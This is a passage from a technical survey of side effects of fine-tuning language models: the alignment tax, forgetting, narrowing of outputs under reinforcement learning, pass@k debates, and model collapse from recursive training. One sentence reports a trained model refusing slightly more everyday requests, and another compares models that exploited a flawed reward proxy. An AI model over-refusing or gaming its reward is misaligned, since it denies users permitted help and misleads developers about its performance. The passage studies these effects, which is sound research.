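The advantage of reinforcement learning is also less clear outside controlled experiments. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 public models with the versions they were trained from, and found similar patterns of forgetting after both kinds of reasoning training. But these models also differed in their data and in much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

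### The first measurements of the alignment tax

OpenAI drew attention to the alignment tax in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model that lost some performance on standard language tasks. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI's remedy was to mix a pretraining-like objective into the reinforcement learning. This is a form of replay, in which a model keeps training on old material while it learns something new.

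Lin and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on its own responses, chosen by best-of-n, and found that the alignment tax rose with the reward. The remedies they compared, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes and training only a small set of added weights, all reduced the tax but also reduced the reward.

The best remedy Lin and colleagues tested was simply to average the weights from before and after preference training. This gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method. It also beat replay on two of three benchmarks, even when they replayed four times as much pretraining data as they used for preference training. The replayed data was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it covered very little of what the model had learned.

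The earlier example partly explains why averaging works. A model at d = 5 has a net value of −0.26. Averaging its weights equally with the original ones reduces d to 2.5, which cuts the damage to a quarter but keeps 92% of the benefit, raising the net value to 0.61. This doesn't explain why averaging works better than stopping early, which can also reduce d. Lin and colleagues suggest that averaging also combines different features that the two models learned for the same purpose.

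Harmon and colleagues found averaging less dependable. It made two of the three models they tested worse, one severely, and slightly improved the third. They suspect that training had moved these models' weights unusually far. The quadratic approximation may fail over such distances, and the midpoint between two good sets of weights can then be bad.

### Recent estimates

For *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Lian and colleagues trained models directly on human preferences about harmlessness. They measured the tax as the drop in average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics. They measured the alignment gain as the increase in how often the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

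| Training data | Llama 8B: general average | Llama 8B: alignment gain | Qwen 7B: general average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.86 | – | 81.52 |
| All preference pairs | 71.44 | 8.67 | 80.03 |
| Random 5% | 75.78 | 7.00 | 80.82 |
| Selected 5% | 75.93 | 10.82 | 81.39 |

Training the Llama model on all the data lowered its general ability by 5.4 points. Training on a random 5% of the data avoided four fifths of that drop, so most of the benefit came from using less data. Careful selection preserved hardly any more ability in this model, though it raised the alignment gain. Selection made a larger difference to general ability in the Qwen model.

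Kim and colleagues also divided the preference data into equal fifths and trained a separate model on each, to compare kinds of data while keeping the amount the same. The most harmful pairs were those in which the original model already assigned one response a much higher probability than the other. Training on the fifth with the most extreme pairs lowered general ability by 3.48 points and improved alignment by 1.75, while training on the fifth with the least extreme pairs lowered general ability by only 0.08 points and improved alignment by 3.33. If the model already gives the preferred response a much higher probability, it has little left to learn from the pair, but training still changes the weights.

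Sun and colleagues found a much larger loss in one skill. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supervised safety training followed by direct preference training, using 10,000 safety examples, and then compared several remedies.

| Llama 8B | StrongReject (resisting harmful requests) | IFEval (instruction following) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
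| Safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| With weight averaging | 83.3 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| With general data mixed in | 75.7 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| With gradient projection | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

Safety training lowered the model's score by 24 points on instruction following but only 2 on general knowledge, so the size of the alignment tax depends heavily on the benchmark. Projection recovered 14 of the 24 points and kept most of the safety gain. Weight averaging recovered more points than projection but lost more of the safety gain.

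Projection protects only what the reference examples represent. In a test on a Qwen model, preference training lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. With reference examples of helpful answers, projection raised it to only 1.9%. Adding examples about truthfulness brought it to 3.4%. Developers therefore have to know which abilities are at risk, much as they would under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to hold unscored attributes constant.

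Training can make a model safer without reducing its general ability, according to a comparison of methods in *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026). The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.9 on general benchmarks, and 4.6% of harmful requests succeeded. Training with W-DOOR made both worse, lowering the average to 54.2 and raising the success rate of harmful requests to 8.9%. BFPO improved both, to 69.5 and 3.8%. SafeSteer's own method trains on 100 harmful prompts and directly adjusts the probabilities of just 50 tokens associated with refusal. It reduced the success rate to 1.5%, with an average of 69.2.

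A low tax can also mean that the training did very little. In the same comparison, another gradient-projection method, NSPO, left the general average at 68.9, but 4.7% of harmful requests still succeeded.

### When alignment training costs nothing

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report an OpenAI experiment in which alignment training came with higher general performance. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. A second model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The model with the alignment data did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its general abilities did not decline.

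| Test | Usual data | With 5% alignment data | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.047 (0.022 to 0.071) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | 0.071 (0.048 to 0.094) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.048 (−0.011 to 0.107) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.012 (−0.035 to 0.059) |

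The gains in science and software engineering are statistically clear, while the other two could be due to chance. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't explain why the alignment data helped. They compared only one model of each kind, so ordinary variation between training runs may have contributed to the gains. The model also refused slightly more everyday requests, 2.7% compared with 1.5%.

This setup differs from most studies of the alignment tax, which give a finished model a separate round of safety training. Here the model kept training on its other skills in the remaining 95% of the data, which should correct much of the interference as it arises. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts even earlier, adding alignment data to the pretraining mix, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

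Reinforcement learning can even improve a model's recall of facts it learned earlier. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about obscure facts that it had probably never seen. They then tested it on questions it had failed in three earlier runs, about common facts that had probably appeared often in its pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model answered 10.1% of these correctly. After supervised training on the same obscure facts, it answered only 1.0% correctly, so luck on a fourth attempt can't explain the improvement.

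On-policy practice again worked better than training on fixed data. Training the model once on a fixed set of its own correct answers brought recall to 2.4%. Training it on new answers that it generated as it changed brought recall to 9.6%, almost as high as with full reinforcement learning. The training questions didn't contain the test facts, so the model must have become better at retrieving what it already knew.

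### Telling erased from suppressed abilities

A model whose benchmark score drops may still have the ability being tested. Harmon and colleagues looked at individual answers and found that some specialized coding models replied to ordinary questions with code, which made the answers hard to extract. When asked to pick an option by letter, some gave a number instead. Such answers lowered the benchmark score as though the models had lost knowledge. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem in the coding models they tried it on.

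Averages can also hide forgetting, because newly learned answers offset forgotten ones. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterward, then subtract the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, a model that guessed on every true-or-false question both times would appear to have forgotten about 25% of them. By this measure, most of the public models showed little or moderate forgetting. Losses were largest in cultural and general knowledge, and narrow training on code caused more forgetting than training on a broad mix.

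Prompts can reveal a great deal of hidden knowledge. Zhang and colleagues asked Kimi-K2.5, a large Chinese model, to identify medical codes in a multiple-choice test. Without its reasoning mode, it scored 70%. When the prompt told it to work through the code system level by level, it scored 88%, and the share of questions it got wrong in all three attempts fell from 29% to 6%. The weights were the same in both tests, so the score on the direct questions understated what the model knew.

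Retraining offers another test. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a little retraining can revive forgotten abilities.

In Sun's experiment, averaging the safety-trained Llama model's weights with the original model's recovered almost four fifths of the loss in instruction following while keeping about three fifths of the gain on StrongReject. Developers can therefore partly separate the gains from the losses. But this doesn't show how much of the ability to follow instructions the safety-trained model had kept, because the original weights could restore it even if training had erased it completely.

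Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal activity instead. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original and trained models, and measured how similar each trained model's representations were to the original's. The similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training, although both trained models were about equally good at the new task. This suggests that supervised training changed more than the format of the answers, though a changed representation may still contain the same information.

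Zhang and colleagues found that training changed how models represented questions much more than how they represented statements of the same facts. This fits the idea that stored facts survive while access to them changes. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, cautions that existing studies don't establish that later training affects only style or leaves a model's reasoning circuits intact.

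Lin, Kim, Sun and Li and their colleagues measured the alignment tax mainly by comparing benchmark scores before and after training. These comparisons don't show how much of the loss a better prompt or brief retraining would recover, so the share of the tax that is true erasure is still unknown.

### A flawed proxy or any narrow training?

Models can forget other abilities even when the proxy isn't flawed. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model on arithmetic puzzles with supervised learning, using only correct answers, and it lost 36 points on other tasks. Reinforcement learning on the same puzzles produced a larger gain with no measurable loss on other tasks, so narrow training doesn't always cause forgetting. The training method and the distance the policy moves seem to matter more than whether the task is narrow.

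Flaws in the proxy can add to the loss of general ability. Kim and colleagues sorted preference pairs by the difference in length between the two responses. Training on the fifth with the most similar lengths lowered general ability by 0.38 points, while training on the fifth with the largest differences lowered it by 2.19, for about the same alignment gain. In pairs with very different lengths, the training signal partly reflects length instead of quality.

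Wu and Tang's programming experiment comes closest to isolating the proxy's contribution. On the two benchmarks not used in training, the models that exploited the proxy trailed the honestly trained ones by 2 to 11 points. These gaps are much smaller than the largest losses that supervised training on correct answers caused. This comparison is loose because the models, tasks and training methods all differ. A cleaner experiment would vary only the accuracy of the reward and test abilities unrelated to the training task.

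The answer also depends on the true goal. If a developer wants a model to keep all its old abilities, a score that covers only the new task is an incomplete proxy, however accurately it measures that task. But forgetting differs from the trade-offs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where an optimizer lowers unscored qualities to free resources that raise the score. Interference may damage old abilities without raising the score. Damage to instruction following made Sun's 0.5-billion-parameter model almost no safer, and a different update rule avoided that damage.

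## Narrowing of the model's outputs

Interference damages abilities that the new training doesn't use. Optimization can also reduce performance on the trained task itself, by concentrating the policy on a few kinds of response until the others become rare. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

The narrowing is easiest to see when a prompt asks for something random. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities make up 75% of the cities Gemma-3 names. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

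Mode collapse isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that, on some datasets, some models produce more varied text than the human writing they should match.

### Why maximizing a score concentrates the policy

Putting any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces a policy's average score, so without a penalty, the optimal policy gives the top-scoring response every time. If several responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them has the same average score, so the score provides no reason to keep more than one.

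With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy π* is the tilted policy from earlier with λ = 1/β, which reweights a response with score r by e^(r/β). It is optimal because the penalized objective can take the form

E_π[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

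How much the policy narrows depends on the differences in score relative to β. Suppose two responses are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 0.1. With β = 0.1, the higher-scoring one ends up with 73% of their combined probability. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Responses with equal scores keep the same probabilities relative to each other. With a checker that only passes or fails answers, the exact optimum would therefore keep all correct solutions in their original proportions to one another.

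### How training amplifies small differences

Real training often doesn't keep those proportions, because the policy learns from its own samples. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each response. Under the basic policy-gradient algorithm, a response's log-weight changes in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. Of two equally good responses, the more common one therefore gets the larger boost and becomes even more common.

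Suppose a policy solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. Applying the rule in many small steps gives these results:

| Attempts that succeed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 10% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% |

Methods A and B are equally correct, but B is less common at the end than at the start. The KL-penalized optimum would have kept the original three-to-one ratio, with B at about 25%.

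Rare methods have a further disadvantage, since a response that the policy never samples is never reinforced. In a group of eight attempts, a method with a 1% chance per attempt appears about 8% of the time, and one with a 0.01% chance appears less than 0.1% of the time. Whenever a rare method is absent and another method succeeds, the successful method becomes more likely and the rare one less likely. Even two methods that start equally common can become unequal if one happens to be sampled more often early on.

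Cui and colleagues show that reinforcing a common successful response reduces the policy's randomness, while reinforcing a rare one increases it. In their experiments, the common successes dominated throughout training.

### A preference for typical text

Human preferences can narrow a policy too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better. They model the reward as

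r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π_ref(y),

where the reference model's probability stands in for how typical a response is. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. If three equally good jokes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, γ = 3 changes them to 78%, 17% and 5%.

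Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality.

We can't calculate γ for a real model from these figures, because β depends on the developer's reward scale. Correctness also isn't the only thing that matters in a response. Typical wording may be easier to read, so some of the apparent bias may be a sensible judgment of quality. The result is still evidence for a cause of narrowing that a more accurate model of people's ratings wouldn't remove.

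### What RLHF does to variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that summarized Reddit posts. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, then measured how much the summaries of the same post varied in wording and meaning and how often they contradicted one another. Summaries varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, but contradicted one another about as often.

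Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model didn't make them more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain the change. Models trained to follow general instructions showed no meaningful loss of variety, though the measures used suit short texts better than long ones.

This loss of variety came with better summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which the models had not trained on. In a separate comparison on multi-step instructions, which were also unfamiliar to the models, RLHF's advantage was even larger.

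Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety. They had expected that it might restore some variety by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. The result is hard to reconcile with the formula for the optimal policy, and it suggests that practical training doesn't reach that optimum.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

In mathematics and programming, researchers often measure variety indirectly, by comparing pass@k at small and large k. Suppose training raises a model's probability of solving one problem from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers its probability of solving another from 0.05 to 0.

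| Attempts per problem | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The trained model is clearly better with one attempt, but the original is better with three or more because it will eventually solve the second problem and the trained model won't.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, can make some problems harder for the model to solve. Problems share strategies in a language model, and a strategy that works on few problems loses out to one that works on many. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that no problem would become harder if each had its own separate policy and the updates were free of sampling noise.

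For instance, suppose strategy A solves nine problems out of ten and strategy B solves only the tenth. The model starts by using A 50% of the time, B 5% and a useless strategy 45%. Multiplying each probability by exp(λ × the strategy's average success), with λ = 3, and renormalizing raises A to 93% and lowers B to 0.8%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 46% to 84%, but the chance of solving the tenth problem within 64 attempts drops from 96% to 42%.

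### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in many real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

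In the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The KL result agrees with the unexpected finding from Kirk and colleagues.

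Less random sampling explains only part of the trained models' loss of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, until a trained model's outputs were as random as the original's. Its coverage improved but stayed below the original's.

They also argue that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning. The original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved, and it assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. The second finding comes from only two problems, with 16 solutions to each. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions outperformed its own original at every number of attempts tested.

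### Does pass@k measure ability?

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning on hard problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the crossover, though the AIME sample is small.

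Pass@k also can't show that a model is incapable of solving a problem, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. And a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use to a user unless something can pick out the correct attempt.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that a lower average pass@k may hide real gains in reliability. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, then pass@k rises at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1) as p increases. For p = 1/8 and k = 256, this rate is practically zero, because the model is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Improving its reliability on such a problem barely raises pass@256, but it can narrow the policy and lower pass@256 on other problems.

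During training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became able to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the original model's on the harder benchmarks.

This second result can be explained without new skills. When all eight attempts are wrong, training can only make those answers less likely, which spreads probability over all the others. Some correct answers may then turn up more often simply because the model's outputs are more varied.

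### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Liu's theorem is the strongest formal argument that raising a model's average accuracy must reduce its chance of solving at least one problem. The theorem assumes that each strategy is the only one that solves some set of problems, so making one strategy more common makes the model less likely to solve problems that need another. If only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems, the original model must also overtake the trained one when both get enough attempts at each problem (large k).

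Liu's counterexample shows why the first assumption matters. Each of three strategies is the best at a different problem, but the third is nearly as good as the best one on the other two. Shifting all the probability to the third strategy raises average accuracy without lowering it on any problem.

The theorem also assumes that each strategy's success rate is fixed, so training can only change how often the model uses each one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" follows largely from this assumption. It no longer holds if training makes a strategy more reliable.

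*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this happens on problems with many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and has only a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising its accuracy on each step to 90% lets it solve the problem in 35% of single attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems it almost never solved before. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

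Longer training alone doesn't settle the dispute. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the same training problems, Chen and colleagues' model improved from 37.3% to 37.7% on single attempts, averaged over two benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The choice of training problems seems to matter more. Their method concentrates training on problems the model rarely solves. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%, while a standard algorithm lowered pass@256 to 68.7%.

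On AIME 2025, the same method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. Its single-attempt accuracy is slightly lower than that of standard training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that a suitable ordering of problems can take a model beyond what the original model could do.

Two other recent papers support the sceptics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models internally represent errors in arithmetic reasoning, and concludes that reinforcement learning changes which outputs they tend to produce but not these representations. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a way to preserve coverage of problems that the original model only sometimes solves, and suggests that extending coverage will take other methods, such as learning from a stronger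 model, search or a curriculum.

The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Standard training on a fixed set of problems often reduces coverage, but it doesn't have to. The evidence from Yue and Chen and their colleagues comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a limit on what larger models can gain from longer and more varied training.

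### Why narrowing usually gives a plateau

Cui and colleagues measured narrowing by entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens a policy generates, where p is each token's probability. Entropy is zero when the policy has no randomness left. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start, while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their improvement in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

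A simple formula fits the relation between accuracy R and entropy H:

R = b − a·e^H.

With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, the formula gives an accuracy of 34% at an entropy of 0.6, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero, so a model whose entropy has fallen to 0.1 can gain only two more percentage points. When fitted to only the first 36 training steps, the formula predicted the final accuracy of Qwen models to within about 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

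The fit alone doesn't prove that falling entropy causes the plateau, because entropy and accuracy both change during training. Better evidence comes from limiting the updates that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an average accuracy of 52.2%, compared with 45.8% under standard training. On AIME 2024, it reached 36.8%, compared with 21.8%. The model could therefore improve beyond the plateau. Cui and colleagues caution that the formula may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns.

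In this formula, accuracy never falls as entropy declines. If a checker is accurate, losing some correct solutions doesn't make the remaining ones wrong, but the model stops finding better ones.

### When narrowing makes performance fall

Performance falls if the task needs varied outputs. Search and repeated attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that a model that can no longer solve these problems is less useful for such methods, even as its single-attempt accuracy improves.

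*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO that had to find out users' preferences by asking questions. It asked eight very different users the same three questions in the same order. An identical first question is reasonable because the model knows nothing about the user yet, but by the third it should have adapted to the user's answers.

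In creative tasks, alignment training makes much of a model's variety hard to reach with ordinary prompts, but that variety is still in the weights. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses along with their probabilities, instead of a single response. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Models asked to name a US state mostly gave one of a few, such as California and Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for a distribution, it gave one close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

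Narrowing could also hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs if they need a method that the policy has dropped. The evidence for this is weak. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF did better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs. Training on one set of mathematics problems also improved Chen's model on others when it had a single attempt, and the losses appeared only when it had many attempts.

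The most direct harm comes when the policy settles on a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and gives three other wrong answers 10% of the time each. If the reward model favours typical answers regardless of whether they are right, γ = 3 lowers accuracy to 29% and γ = 10 lowers it to 5%. The model also becomes much more confident. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that confidence matched accuracy less closely in models that lost more entropy. An accurate checker could reverse the error, but only while the right answer still appears among the sampled attempts.

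## Training on filtered model outputs: model collapse

A model's wrong answers can pass to later models, because developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Some do this on purpose to get more training examples, while others collect the text along with everything else they take from the web. Model collapse is the degradation that can build up over generations of such training. It can happen without a proxy, so we have to separate the effects of copying model outputs from the effects of selecting among them.

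### Copying without selection

In the simplest version, a researcher fits a model to real data, draws a new dataset of the same size from the model, fits a second model to that dataset alone, and repeats.

Suppose each model is a normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood to n = 100 values drawn from the previous model. The variance estimate is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean lies closer to the sampled values than the true mean does, the estimate is on average only (n − 1)/n, or 99%, of the true variance. Expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

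Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in any one chain of models still goes to zero with probability 1. Random errors multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. With 100 samples, a typical chain loses half its variance in about 68 generations, while a few chains with enormous variance keep the average constant. Under the maximum-likelihood estimate, the bias shortens this to about 34 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is what matters in practice, since training a large model many times and averaging the results is too expensive.

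The mean drifts too, because each sample mean has a random error. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the mean eventually settles at a value that is generally not the true one. The number of generations before the variance disappears grows roughly in proportion to n.

### Why rare cases go first

Text is more like a list of separate items than a bell curve. An item with probability q is missing from a sample of M items with probability (1 − q)ᴹ. If we expect the item to appear once, it has about a 37% chance of being missing. If it is missing, a model that copies the frequencies in its data gives it zero probability, and no later model in the chain will produce it.

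Suresh and colleagues derive that a rare word appearing c times in the original data survives k generations with probability of about 1 − exp(−c·g), where g is 1 for the first generation and becomes 1 − e^(−g) with each further generation.

| Appearances in the original data | Chance of surviving 10 generations | Chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
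| 100 | almost 100% | 86% |

A rare word's expected share never changes, because the few rare words that survive tend to become more common, which offsets the loss of the others. After enough generations, only one word remains, and each word's chance of being that one equals its original share.

Real language models give every sequence some probability, so a lost phrase could reappear by chance, but the data no longer contain any evidence of how common it should be. Each dataset depends on the original only through the model before it, so later generations need outside information to recover what an earlier sample missed.

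### The founding experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues published the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in *Nature* in 2024. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data. Besides finite samples, they attribute errors to models too simple to represent the data and to training that doesn't find the best fit. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters puts much of its probability in the gap between them, no matter how much data there is.

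The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2, which reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 34 means predicting the next token is as hard as guessing among 34 equally likely ones. From each 64-token block of the training text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next generation of the model on this dataset and repeated the process, with five separate runs.

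When none of the original data was kept, the models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points, but either way the later models did far better than the original perplexity of 115. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

The outputs shifted toward text to which the first model assigned a high probability, though a few were text that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages.

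### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers don't usually throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested both replacing the data in each generation and adding the new outputs to all the earlier data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when they replaced the data, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it.

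Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tried replacing each dataset with a larger one made entirely of new outputs. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered as well as the amount of data. The original data only had to come from outside the chain of models. It could itself be model output, as with TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

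A linear regression model explains the difference. Each generation fits a line to the previous model's predictions plus fresh random noise. If the data are replaced, each generation's noise adds the same amount to the squared error, so after n generations the error is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up 1/i of the dataset when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times the first model's.

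| Generation | Error if replaced | Error if replaced with ever larger datasets | Error if accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Performance therefore keeps declining when new data replace the old, but levels off when the data accumulate. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the π²/6 limit to many other standard statistical models. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves for regression and normal distributions that collapse occurs unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stay in the pool.

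The plateau is still a poor result for so much data. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the error to about 1% of its initial value, while 99 synthetic batches raised it by 63%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

Accumulation didn't fully protect every kind of model either. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces even though the original photographs stayed in the training set.

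Developers may also be unable to train on all the data that accumulates. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, tested a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool, and found gradual degradation. They also showed that when a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to all the accumulated data, its expected variance settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its starting value, where n is the number of samples per generation. For n = 100, this is about 98%.

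### A constant share of real data

Another option is to add fresh real data to every generation. Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, prove for transformers that learn from examples in their prompts that a constant share of real data is enough for the chain to converge. However, the chain may converge to a distribution that differs from the real one.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, work out what repeated retraining converges to for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In practice, developers stop removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, so a trace of noise remains. If a share α of each generation's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model, this noise builds up, even when every model learns perfectly, until the outputs are a mixture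 of increasingly blurred copies of the real data.

Fine detail suffers most. If a single generation preserves a fraction r of some feature, their formula implies that the chain eventually preserves

αr / (1 − (1 − α)r).

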